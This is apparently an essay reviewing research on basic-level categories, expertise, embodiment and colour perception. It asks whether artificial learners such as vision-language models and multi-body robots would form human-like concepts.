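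Basic names tend to be short and common, which might have made these responses faster. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) describes a test in which Murphy and Smith removed this advantage by teaching people invented names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools. They had arranged the tools' features to make the middle level the most distinctive. People again responded fastest at the middle level, so the arrangement of features can produce the effect without familiar words.

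Children use basic categories early. When Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds two pictures from one basic category and an unrelated third, the children paired the right two 99 per cent of the time. They were right only 55 per cent of the time when the matching pictures came from different basic categories, such as a cat and a fish. They could name only 65 per cent of the basic pairs, so they didn't rely entirely on words.

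Sarah, an American child recorded at the earliest stage of speech, used almost only basic names for the objects in the study. When 30 three-year-olds named pictures, 269 of their 270 names were basic. These results are weaker evidence about objects than the sorting experiment because children learn names from adults, who also prefer basic names, so first words reflect the language around the child as well as the child's own categories.

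### Why "tree" and "bird" were basic

In experiments by Rosch and colleagues, students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic. The researchers had expected "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" to be basic, as the work of anthropologists such as Berlin implied. The students listed ten attributes for trees in general and, on average, only one more for an oak, maple or birch.

The researchers' main explanation was that students who lived in cities didn't know the features that distinguish one tree from another. This fits the later nature walk on which American students could say only "tree" for most species. Ignorance explains less about birds, because the students matched cardinals, eagles and sparrows to their names without error but still called them all birds when they could choose the name.

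The structure available to a learner also depends on where the learner lives. Across all the species in North America, oaks and maples overlap in leaf shape and seeds. Berlin replied that a folk taxonomy covers only the few species in one area, where the gap between oaks and maples can be clear.

The induction experiments showed that people who say "tree" may still reason about oaks as a separate group. So if an AI system says "tree", we would not know from that how it generalises from one oak to another.

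Rosch and colleagues wrote that the attributes a creature can perceive are "species specific", and they did not claim that the clusters exist independently of a perceiver. A dog smells differences that people can't, and its body handles objects differently. Rosch placed the clusters "in the perceived world" in a 1978 passage that Tanaka and Taylor quote in *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991). Rosch and colleagues claimed that the principle by which categories form is universal, but they expected the categories themselves to vary with people's surroundings, interests and knowledge.

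### Category utility

To apply this principle to other learners, we need a way to calculate which level is best. Two simple measures fail. The probability that an object with wings belongs to a category is at least as high for "animal" as for "bird", so this measure favours the broadest category. The probability that a member of the category can fly is higher for "robin" than for "bird", so this one favours the narrowest. Corter and Gluck instead measured how much a category improves someone's guesses about features, a quantity they called *category utility*:

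CU(*c*) = *P*(*c*) × Σ [*P*(*f* | *c*)² − *P*(*f*)²], summed over all features *f*.

*P*(*c*) is the share of all objects that belong to category *c*, *P*(*f*) is the share of all objects that have feature *f*, and *P*(*f* | *c*) is the share of objects in *c* that have *f*.

The probabilities are squared on the assumption that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. If 60 per cent of newspapers have a picture on the cover, a person who guesses "picture" 60 per cent of the time will correctly predict one for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of papers. If 90 per cent of tabloids have a picture, the figure for tabloids is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. When a third of papers are tabloids, this feature adds 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.15, to the category's utility. Black ink adds nothing because every newspaper uses it.

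A small invented example shows how this can favour the middle level. Suppose a learner encounters eight equally common things: kitchen chairs, living-room chairs, kitchen tables, dining tables, Delicious apples, McIntosh apples, Concord grapes and seedless grapes. It detects 22 features:

- one that all the furniture has and one that all the fruit has
- three for each of the middle categories, such as a chair's seat, back and use for sitting
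- one for each of the eight narrow kinds, such as a living-room chair's cushions.

The calculation for "chair" is as follows. Each contribution is the number of features multiplied by the difference between the squared shares.

| Features | Number | Share of all objects | Share of chairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of chairs | 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Features of tables, apples or grapes | 9 | 1/4 | 0 | −0.56 |
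| Feature of furniture | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Feature of fruit | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Features of one kind of chair | 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.47 |
| Features of one kind of anything else | 6 | 1/8 | 0 | −0.09 |

The contributions add up to 3.13. A quarter of the objects are chairs, so the utility of "chair" is 3.13 / 4, or 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.78 for tables, apples and grapes, 0.69 for furniture and fruit, and 0.45 for each narrow kind, so utility is highest at the middle level.

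Learners with other sensors might detect different features of the same eight things. A simple chemical sensor might detect only wood and varnish in the furniture, and sugar and acid in the fruit. A scanner might read only the code on each label, with a different code for each narrow kind.

| What the learner detects | Furniture, fruit | Chairs, tables, apples, grapes | Eight narrow kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
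| The original 22 features | 0.69 | **0.78** | 0.45 |
| Wood, varnish, sugar and acid | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Eight different codes | 0.06 | 0.09 | **0.11** |

The chemical sensor can't distinguish a chair from a table, so separate categories for them would not improve its predictions. Each code the scanner reads belongs to just one narrow kind, so the narrowest categories are best for it. The objects are the same in every row, but the best level depends on the sensor.

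Corter and Gluck applied the formula to lists of attributes for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, which Rosch's participants had produced and Tversky and Hemenway had published. The basic level scored highest for all three. For furniture, basic-level categories averaged 1.54 and narrower ones 0.84. But furniture itself automatically scored zero because the calculation included only furniture, so learning that an object was furniture added no information.

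For a fairer test, Corter and Gluck added an imaginary second group that shared no features with the first. Only five of the nine basic categories still scored higher than their broader category, and "fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". When they assumed that the imaginary group shared two of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again. So the best level also depends on what else a learner has to distinguish.

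The formula's success with human names is limited evidence about other learners because people supplied the features. The formula also gives every feature equal weight. Corter and Gluck justify this by pointing out that people's needs change, so almost any feature could become useful. That reason does not apply to a sorting machine that only has to predict whether something will rot. The broad division between fruit and furniture would give it nearly all the information it needs.

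### Experts and their categories

Differences between people show that shared biology doesn't determine the basic level. One of Rosch's participants had been an aircraft mechanic. Most students knew a short list of attributes that applied to all aeroplanes, but he knew many that distinguished one type from another. He also pictured planes from underneath, where he had worked on them.

Tanaka and Taylor tested this effect with 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other's animals. Outside their own field, participants listed many more new features for "bird" or "dog" than for a particular species or breed. In their own field, they listed almost as many for the species or breed as for "bird" or "dog". About three-quarters of the features listed at this narrower level applied to only one of the species or breeds in the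 study, so they helped tell the animals apart.

Experts also used narrower names for animals in their own field. When naming pictures as quickly as they could, they used a narrow name such as "robin" or "beagle" for 57 per cent of these animals and 21 per cent of the others. Birdwatchers used narrow names for 74 per cent of birds, but dog experts used them for only 40 per cent of dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest this is because birdwatchers spend their time identifying species, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two breeds. In a third experiment, experts recognised animals in their field as quickly by narrow names as by basic ones.

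These experts had the same kind of eyes, hands and brains as everyone else. Their training taught them which features to notice, but it didn't create the differences between robins and crows. In 1978, the anthropologist Janet Dougherty had likewise linked the basic level to people's familiarity with nature. So when city students all say "bird", they agree partly because they all lack experience with nature, and we can't treat their agreement as a fixed property of human minds or a direct reflection of the world.

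### Basic names in AI systems

Vision-language models, AI systems that learn from images and text together, also tend to use basic names. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two small, openly available models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D. They showed the models 50 pictures for each of 565 categories and asked them to describe each picture's main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name.

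| Instruction | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main subject briefly | 60% | 52% |
| Name a relevant kind of expert, then answer as one | 54% | 49% |

Both models used fewer basic names when they answered as experts, as people do in their own field. They also used basic names slightly more often for living things and other biological objects than for other categories. The published counts give about 63 per cent for biological objects and 59 per cent for other categories in Llama, and 54 and 51 per cent in Molmo. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models learn human habits of categorisation from human data.

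The scoring makes the size of the preference uncertain. "Kitchen chair" contains "chair", so a narrow name could count as a basic one. A synonym for the basic name or a mistake about the picture would count against the preference. The expert instruction also used up part of the 30-token limit (a token is a word or piece of a word), so some answers may have ended before they reached the category's name. The published test statistic for Llama's change under this instruction is 77, but the counts give about 14. Even 14 is far more than chance would produce, but the answers could change without any change in the model's categories.

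Human captions alone could produce the preference. Suppose that, of 100 people who caption a picture of a beagle, 80 write "dog", 15 write "beagle" and five write "animal". Training rewards a model for matching these proportions. If the model then answers with its most probable word, it will always answer "dog", even if a finer or broader category would help it predict better. In Rosch's naming experiment, students used basic names in 1,595 of 1,618 recorded answers, so captions by similar people would give a model a very strong pattern to copy. Text by birdwatchers and mechanics could teach a model the expert shift in the same way.

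*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* doesn't compare models trained on different captions, so it can't separate this inherited agreement from a preference that images alone would produce. People also chose the test categories, based on how common and concrete their English names were. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reports that learning from images as well as text mainly helps models use what they know about categories, which makes text a plausible source of much of that knowledge.

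A more informative experiment would train copies of one network on the same pictures with different captions. One copy would learn from "animal", another from "dog" and a third from "beagle". If each copy named things at the level used in its captions, the captions would account for the names. Researchers could then check whether the copies' internal representations still grouped beagles with other dogs, which the names alone can't show.

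### What another learner could share

The middle level is useful because it captures most of the available predictions with few categories. In the furniture and fruit example, adding up the utilities at each level gives the average number of extra features the learner predicts correctly per object. That number is 1.38 for the two broad categories, 3.13 for the four middle ones and 3.63 for the eight narrow ones. Dividing two categories into four more than doubles it, while dividing four into eight adds only 16 per cent.

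This trade-off between informativeness and economy doesn't depend on human biology. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) expresses informativeness as mutual information, which is how much an object's category reveals about its features. Dividing a category can never reduce this amount, so a learner will prefer a middle level only if extra categories have some disadvantage. That disadvantage could come from limited memory, the need to communicate briefly, or the need to learn from only a few examples of each kind.

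An artificial learner under such limits will probably also prefer some level between the broadest and the narrowest. It will prefer "chair" only if it can detect the features that separate chairs from tables and those features matter for its task. A learner with plenty of memory might do better with all eight narrow kinds.

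## How much do shared bodies and needs contribute?

Some features that Rosch's participants listed for chairs, such as "you sit on it", depend on having a human body. Categories such as food and shelter depend on needs that a machine may not have.

### Steps and legs

In 1977 the psychologist James Gibson introduced the term *affordance* for an action that an object or surface makes possible for a particular body. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but an obstacle for a crawling baby. Physicists can measure the ledge without mentioning any animal, but whether it affords sitting also depends on the sitter's body. An affordance is therefore a relation between a body and its surroundings, and Gibson held that it exists whether or not the animal notices it.

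Warren tested the idea on stairs in *Perceiving affordances* (1984). He varied step height relative to the leg length of tall and short participants, and a biomechanical model predicted which stairs they would judge climbable. According to *Climbability*, a short account of the study, people set the limit at 88 per cent of their leg length, which Warren calculated as standing height minus sitting height. He also measured the energy people used in climbing, and the step height that required the least energy predicted the height they preferred by eye. Warren expected both the limit and the lowest-energy height to be constant proportions of leg length for people of similar build.

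Suppose one person is 190 cm tall and has a sitting height of 98 cm, while another is 160 cm tall and has a sitting height of 84 cm. A small two-legged robot has legs 25 cm long. If the 88 per cent limit applies to all of them, their limits are:

| Climber | Leg length | Highest climbable step | Height of a 17 cm stair relative to leg length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall person | 92 cm | 81 cm | 18% |
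| Short person | 76 cm | 67 cm | 22% |
| Small robot | 25 cm | 22 cm | 68% |

The tall person can step onto a 75 cm ledge with difficulty, but the short person cannot. Both people can climb an ordinary stair easily, but it is much closer to the robot's limit, and a 30 cm kerb would stop the robot.

The robot's figures assume that it bends, pushes and balances like a person. A robot on wheels has no leg length for the calculation, and a drone can reach all of these heights. So the ratio carries over between bodies of similar build, but the category "step" does not. People agree about most stairs partly because builders size them to fit human legs.

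A system without legs could learn which surfaces people can climb. For example, a camera system that has to predict where people will walk would benefit from distinguishing a step from a wall. If it learned this distinction, it would represent a fact about human bodies because those bodies are part of its environment.

### People whose bodies differ

Some theories of perception give the observer's own body a larger role. According to motor simulation theories, we recognise an action by unconsciously imitating it. If so, someone born without arms should find it harder to recognise what other people do with theirs.

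Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born without upper limbs and concluded that vision alone could be enough to perceive and interpret actions, even when there was very little to see. They softened this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), after testing three more people and comparing all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs.

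In one experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar, in clips that lengthened in steps until they could name the action. People born without upper limbs needed a median of 4.3 steps, slightly fewer than the other participants' 4.7. In another experiment, an actor appeared only as 12 moving dots marking his head, pelvis and main joints. The seven participants who had legs but no typical arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 other actions, compared with 14 and 17 in the comparison group. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them, so the sparse display caused the difficulty.

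A person can therefore have the category "playing the guitar" without ever moving an arm, although experience of moving one seems to help when visual information is poor. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reaches a similar conclusion from people born with facial paralysis, at least some of whom recognise expressions efficiently. Bodily experience matters more in some other tasks. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether a pictured hand was left or right. People born with one hand made more errors than either two-handed people or amputees.

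These studies test the effect of a person's own experience of movement but leave much of human biology and culture in place. The participants grew up among people who used their arms and talked about what they were doing. They also inherited brains that evolved in ancestors with arms. Some had a short arm or a few fingers, and one had working hands just below the shoulders. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that unusually efficient vision might have compensated for missing limbs, but think this is less likely because some patients who lose control of their movements as adults also recognise actions normally.

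The results make it plausible that an AI system without hands could recognise guitar playing from video, but they don't help us predict whether it would form that category if it had never encountered people or guitars.

Handedness is a much more common bodily difference. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Casasanto proposed that people associate good things with the side on which they act more easily. In his first experiment, participants read about a character who loves pandas and hates zebras, or the reverse. They then drew the animal he loved in a box on one side of him and the animal he hated in a box on the other. Right-handers tended to put the animal he loved on the right, and left-handers tended to put it on the left.

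Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the 'bad' and the 'good' go*, repeated the experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries, who wrote or typed the animals' initials instead of drawing them. Of the right-handers, 61 per cent put the good animal on the right, compared with 42 per cent of the left-handers. The odds of choosing the right side were 2.18 times as high for right-handers (95 per cent confidence interval 1.57 to 3.06). The replication supports Casasanto's finding, but the estimate for left-handers is less certain because the sample included only 154 of them.

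Yamada and colleagues conclude that individual experience, rather than culture, determines the association. Their data support a role for experience better than they rule out a role for culture. Handedness still had an effect when the analysis allowed for differences between countries, but the share of right-handers who chose the right ranged from 44 per cent in Iran to 77 per cent in India.

*Specific to Whose Body?* notes that many cultures associate the right side with good things, as in the English phrase "my right-hand man". Like counting in tens, this convention may come from a shared feature of human bodies, since most people are right-handed. A robot with two identical grippers would have no bodily reason to develop it. But handedness affected only where participants put the animal they considered good for Bob, not which animal that was. The experiment is evidence that bodies affect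 what people associate with "good", but much weaker evidence that left- and right-handers have different concepts of goodness.

### Food, poison and shelter

Categories such as food, poison and shelter depend on needs as well as on the things themselves. Bread, oysters and honey have little in common physically, but people can eat all of them. Poisons are just as varied, and whether a substance is poisonous depends on the dose and on the animal. A burrow that shelters a rabbit is useless to a horse. A learner that read only DNA might separate the two Columbia Plateau roots, as the elders did, but it would have no reason to class one of them as food.

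Suppose a warehouse robot handles equal numbers of sealed sacks of flour, plaster, sugar and sand. Flour and plaster are fine powders, while sugar and sand are coarser. If the robot only has to predict how fine the contents are, the category "food" doesn't help it and has a category utility of zero, because half of the food is fine and so is half of everything else.

Now suppose mice gnaw the sacks of flour and sugar but leave the others alone. If the robot also has to predict which sacks will be damaged, the utility of grouping flour with sugar is 0.5 × (1² − 0.5²), or 0.375. The robot then has a reason to form a category that resembles food, although it never eats. But the category covers what mice eat, so it would differ from the human one wherever mice and people eat different things.

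A machine can have needs, such as recharging its battery and keeping its electronics dry. A roof could be a shelter for both a person and a robot. A charging point would do for the robot roughly what food does for a person, so both might have a concept of "something that restores my energy". They could translate that general concept between them, even though a list of foods would not help the robot recognise a charging point.

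### Robots trained together

Robotics researchers can vary bodies much more than human bodies differ, and can measure how much experience with some bodies helps a learner control another. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey, describes CrossFormer, a single network trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 types of robot, including arms, wheeled robots, four-legged robots and flying ones. CrossFormer performed as well as networks designed for each robot, so sharing one network across bodies didn't clearly reduce performance, though this comparison doesn't show that sharing improved it.

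The benefit is easier to see with robots that the network has never controlled. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports experiments with 1,012 simulated walking robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The researchers held back 20 per cent of the robots for testing and trained a separate controller for each of the rest. They then trained one network to imitate these controllers, given a description of each robot's joints. Using all the training robots instead of 5 per cent of them could double the reward, a score for walking well, on the unfamiliar robots. The improvement levelled off at about 100 training robots for four- and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. Adding more kinds of robot helped more than adding data from a small, fixed set.

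Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, did a similar experiment with simulated robot arms that pick up, place, open and close things. Their training set had 800,196 robots, though they describe it as a million. The network succeeded in 63.0 per cent of trials with unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar scenes. When they trained it on only an eighth of the robots, success fell to 36.2 per cent. But there were only about 1.3 demonstrations per robot, so removing robots also removed most of the demonstrations, and the fall can't be attributed to the loss of bodily variety alone.

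The network still needed information about the body it was controlling. Without a description of the arm's joints in relation to the scene, success in simulation fell by 5.1 points. On a real arm unlike most of those in training, the full network completed 13 of 20 trials, and the version without the description completed none.

*CIALLO*, by Choo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), explicitly separates shared learning from body-specific learning. One part of the system represents what a robot is about to do over a short period, called its intent. Another part uses a code for the particular robot to turn this intent into commands for its joints. To add a new robot, the researchers adjust its code and the labels for its arms and controls, using a recording of at most ten seconds, and leave the shared network unchanged. Using another robot's code to convert intents into commands made the average error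 about 25 times as large.

With 20 demonstrations per task, a system using this method succeeded in 76.7 per cent of trials on two real robots, compared with 70.0 per cent for an existing system that the researchers retrained in full. The two systems differ in several ways, so the gain may not come entirely from sharing. Training also rewarded the network for giving similar representations to actions, their visible effects and the matching human instructions, so the shared intents are not evidence that robots with different bodies would arrive at the same representations without such training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes another system, in which the designers themselves decided that robots would share the commands for opening and closing a gripper but not those for arms with different joints.

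Robots with the same goal may also need different methods to achieve it. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, give the example of unfolding a garment. One robot can shake it open, while another that can't move fast enough has to unfold it step by step. OmniAct's network made a similar adjustment for arm length. When an object was at the edge of a short arm's reach, the network moved the arm in from the side, but it moved a longer arm in from above at the same distance.

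All these arms can reach and grasp objects without colliding with themselves, because Fan and colleagues discarded the designs that couldn't. About four in every thousand candidates passed. The network's success across the remaining arms is therefore good evidence about other robots that can grasp, but much weaker evidence about a learner that can't hold anything. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) reports that current methods still struggle when a new robot differs greatly from those in training.

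## How much do shared senses contribute?

Nearly everyone sees colour with the same three types of light receptor, whereas people differ in height and handedness, and a few are born without arms. Colour is therefore the clearest case of a category that people might share because they share a sense.

### Two lights, one colour

Light varies continuously in wavelength, and Dediu (2024), in *Inter-individual and cross-linguistic diversity meet… the color lexicon*, puts the visible range at about 360 to 780 nanometres. People see colour using three types of receptor, called cones, which respond most strongly to short (S), medium (M) or long (L) wavelengths. A cone's response depends on how much light it absorbs and does not indicate its wavelength, so the brain receives only three numbers, however complicated the light is.

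Two different lights can produce the same three cone responses. The following example uses invented sensitivities and only four bands of light. The cone columns show how strongly each cone type responds to one unit of light in a band, and the last two columns show how many units each light contains in that band.

| Band | S cone | M cone | L cone | Light A | Light B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
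| Green | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Light A is pure yellow. The M cones respond with 2 × 5 = 10 and the L cones with 2 × 8 = 16. Light B mixes green and red but produces the same responses, 8 + 2 × 1 = 10 in the M cones and 6 + 2 × 5 = 16 in the L cones. Neither light affects the S cones. People therefore see the same colour, while a spectrometer, which measures each band separately, records two different lights. Lights that match in this way are called *metamers*. Most colour screens depend on them, since they produce yellow by mixing red and green.

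Everyone with these cones will agree that A and B are the same colour, and surveying more societies won't change that, because the match depends on the cones. A sensor with a fourth channel that responded only to yellow light would tell the two lights apart.

A sensor with fewer channels distinguishes fewer lights. For a person without L cones, two units of yellow would also match ten units of red, because both give an M response of 10. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, red-green colour blindness affects about 8 per cent of men and 0.6 per cent of women of European origin. Colour-blind people can still learn to name colours because they grow up with the same language and traffic lights as everyone else, so a shared vocabulary can hide a difference between sensors.

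### Colour words across languages

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the colour words of 20 languages. They proposed that 11 basic categories could describe the colour vocabularies of a wide range of languages. In English, these are black, white, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, orange, pink, purple and grey.

The World Color Survey followed between 1976 and 1980. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reports that researchers interviewed an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrial societies. Each speaker named the colour of each of 330 chips, shown one at a time in a fixed random order. Ten chips ranged from black to white, and the other 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness.

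The languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have, and many use a single word for green and blue. But their terms tend to centre on similar colours. Kay and Terry Regier showed in 2003 that terms from different languages cluster more closely than chance would predict.

Speakers of one language can disagree considerably about colour names. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania had no name for the colour of many tiles and little consensus about most of the others. The familiar categories appeared only in the pattern of how individuals used their terms. *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* (Jraissati and Douven, 2018) points out that most studies have used highly saturated colours, so we know much less about how people divide the duller ones.

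### Why the words might agree

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal suggested in 2007 that the agreement comes from the shape of human colour space. They placed the survey's chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. They then scored each possible way of dividing the chips:

*W* = Σ sim(*x*, *y*) + Σ [1 − sim(*x*, *y*)]

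The first sum covers pairs of chips in the same category, and the second covers pairs in different categories. The similarity, sim, falls from 1 towards 0 as distance grows, so the score is high when similar colours share a name and dissimilar ones don't. The chips form an irregular sphere, as *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* explains, so some positions of the boundaries score better than others. On a perfect sphere, rotating all the boundaries together would leave the score unchanged. The highest-scoring divisions resembled those of real languages.

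Regier and colleagues tried this criterion only for up to six categories. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (Jraissati and Douven, 2017) applied it to larger numbers. The results were mixed for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory for eleven, the number in most industrialised societies. The shape of colour space may therefore explain the first few divisions better than the later ones.

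Any learner could follow the rule of grouping similar colours together, but CIELAB distances measure how similar colours look to humans. A machine with different receptors would have a differently shaped colour space, perhaps with more dimensions, so the same rule would put its boundaries in different places. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* links one shared division of colours directly to the cones, through the contrast between different cone types' responses to a colour.

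Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed in 2018 that languages balance the complexity of a colour vocabulary against its accuracy. In their account, an efficient vocabulary minimises

complexity − *β* × accuracy,

where *β* sets how much accuracy is worth. Both quantities are in bits. Complexity is how much information the words carry about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how much of the relevant information about the colour reaches the listener. Two equally common words can carry at most one bit, and eight can carry three. Human languages come close to the best possible trade-off.

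In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found a similar balance in networks that played a colour-discrimination game. The efficiency depended on the networks using discrete signals, like words. They conclude that efficient naming doesn't require specific features of human biology. That is reasonable as a claim about efficiency, but two equally efficient vocabularies can divide colours differently. The best boundaries depend on which colours the learner can tell apart and how often it needs to mention them. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, another experiment with communicating agents, took the colour space, the frequency of each colour and the amount of visual noise from earlier work on human colour naming, so human-like boundaries in such a system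 are partly a result of human-like inputs.

Another explanation is that colour words help people identify objects. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* tests this with photographs of 91 kinds of object. The method sorts the objects' average colours into a limited number of classes, chosen to best predict what each object is. It had some success in finding classes like those in natural languages.

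A learner with a different sensor might find different colours useful for the same objects. Suppose a ripe fruit reflects light A from the table above and an unripe one reflects light B. No human eye could distinguish the two lights, but a learner with four channels would have good reason to put them in different categories.

### Colour categories in a network

de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, asked whether learning to recognise objects can produce colour categories without any colour words. They adapted a method from research on pigeons. An experimenter trains a pigeon to match a few colours, then finds the hues at which it switches from one match to the next. If the switches stay in the same places after training with different colours, the pigeon probably has categories of its own.

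The network, ResNet-18, had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers replaced its final layer and kept the rest fixed. They trained the new layer to classify pictures of the word "color" printed in hues from a few narrow bands, then tested it on the whole range of hues. They repeated this 900 times, using four to nine bands and shifting them slightly each time.

The borders between the network's answers tended to stay at about seven places. They would have moved with the bands if the network had represented hue as a smooth continuum. The results overlapped more with a simulation of fixed categories (74 per cent) than with one in which the borders moved (48 per cent), but they differed significantly from both.

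Ten people, including two of the researchers, did a similar task on an iPad. Each chose which of seven coloured disks best matched a central colour, 1,225 times in all. The borders between their colour categories largely agreed with the network's. Both the people and the network had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green one.

The researchers also trained the same type of network on the same pictures to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. Some of its borders stayed fixed too, but they didn't divide the hues the way people do. The task therefore affected the categories, and the format of the images alone was not enough to make them human-like.

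Even so, the object-trained network had a good deal of human help. People had labelled the objects in its pictures, and the pictures stored colour in red, green and blue channels, a format designed for human eyes that leaves out many differences a spectrometer would record. The experiment is good evidence that human-like colour borders don't require colour words or a human body, but it doesn't test a learner with a different kind of colour sensor.

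Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, found that macaque monkeys don't have shared colour categories, even though they have the same visual encoding as people. This implies that the encoding alone is not enough to produce shared categories. One monkey had a private colour category, which suggests that the capacity to form categories is innate. Garside and colleagues conclude that agreeing on the same categories requires something more, such as language.

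This result is hard to compare with the naming surveys. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) reports that people doing the same task showed several categories, but that these didn't match the World Color Survey either. Other experiments have found apparently stable borders in songbirds, chicks, goldfish and some non-human primates.

Evidence from infants suggests a larger role for the visual system. Babies who can't yet speak pay more attention to a change of colour that crosses a category border than to one that doesn't. De Vries and colleagues note that four of the five distinctions in one infant study follow the axes along which the pathway from the eye to the brain encodes colour. A learner without that pathway would have no particular reason to make the same distinctions.

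Some newer models can't be used to answer this question because their designers built in the similarities. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026), two shades of blue shared 22.8 per cent of their input neurons, while a blue and a green shared 5 per cent. Such a model can test how words affect colour categories, but its inputs already group the blues together.

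### What people know without sight

Comparing people blind from birth with sighted people shows how much sight contributes when most other things stay the same. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people in each group. The participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

The researchers recorded how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile and correlated the results. They also scored the consistency of sighted people's descriptions of their piles, from 0 (no two descriptions share a word) to 1 (everyone uses the same word).

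| Animals sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, the easiest of the three features to describe. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly from descriptions, they should have agreed with the sighted most about colour. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but the blind group's piles showed no colour groups.

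Kim and colleagues argue that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55 per cent thought sharks have scales, as most fish do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, 63 per cent of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only mammal. Among the sighted, 65 per cent chose the parrot, presumably because ostriches and giraffes both have long necks and legs. This inference works well for shape but badly for colour, because closely related animals often differ in colour and unrelated ones often match.

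Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, studied colour in more detail, again with about 20 people in each group. Blind participants agreed less about the colours of particular objects. But when they rated how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour, they reasoned much as sighted people did. Both groups thought two lemons more likely to match than two cars, and both expected stop signs to match because their colour has a function. The groups' judgements about invented objects did not clearly differ.

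Hauptman, Keil and colleagues later asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various man-made objects would have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025). Both groups expected a book of fairy tales to have more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person. A version of GPT-4 trained only on text also gave similar answers.

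A person can know a lot about colour without ever seeing it, but this doesn't show that any learner would acquire the same knowledge. The blind participants spoke the same language as the sighted ones and had heard about lemons and stop signs all their lives. They also shared the rest of human biology, including touch, hearing and a human brain. Sorting animals by colour is better evidence of how lacking a sense affects a learner's concepts. When blind people could neither learn the animals' colours from conversation nor infer them, they largely didn't form the groups that seem obvious to sighted people.

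Sight also seems to matter more for some categories than for others. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differ more for birds and mammals than for places, such as swamps and bays. An ornithologist born blind might judge birds more like a sighted expert does, but nobody seems to have tested this.

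### Pleasant and unpleasant smells

Smell raises the same problem. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people to smell ten substances, each made of a single type of molecule, and rank them by pleasantness. The participants came from nine non-Western cultures, ranging from rainforest hunter-gatherers to city dwellers.

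The identity of the molecule explained 41 per cent of the variation in the rankings, and culture explained 6 per cent. The remaining 54 per cent came from differences between individuals, including noise such as a person's uncertainty about two similar smells. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The method could detect a strong effect of culture. When the researchers simulated one by relabelling the substances differently for each culture, culture explained 41 per cent. When they shuffled people between cultures at random, culture still explained 2 per cent, so the real figure of 6 per cent was only slightly higher than chance would give.

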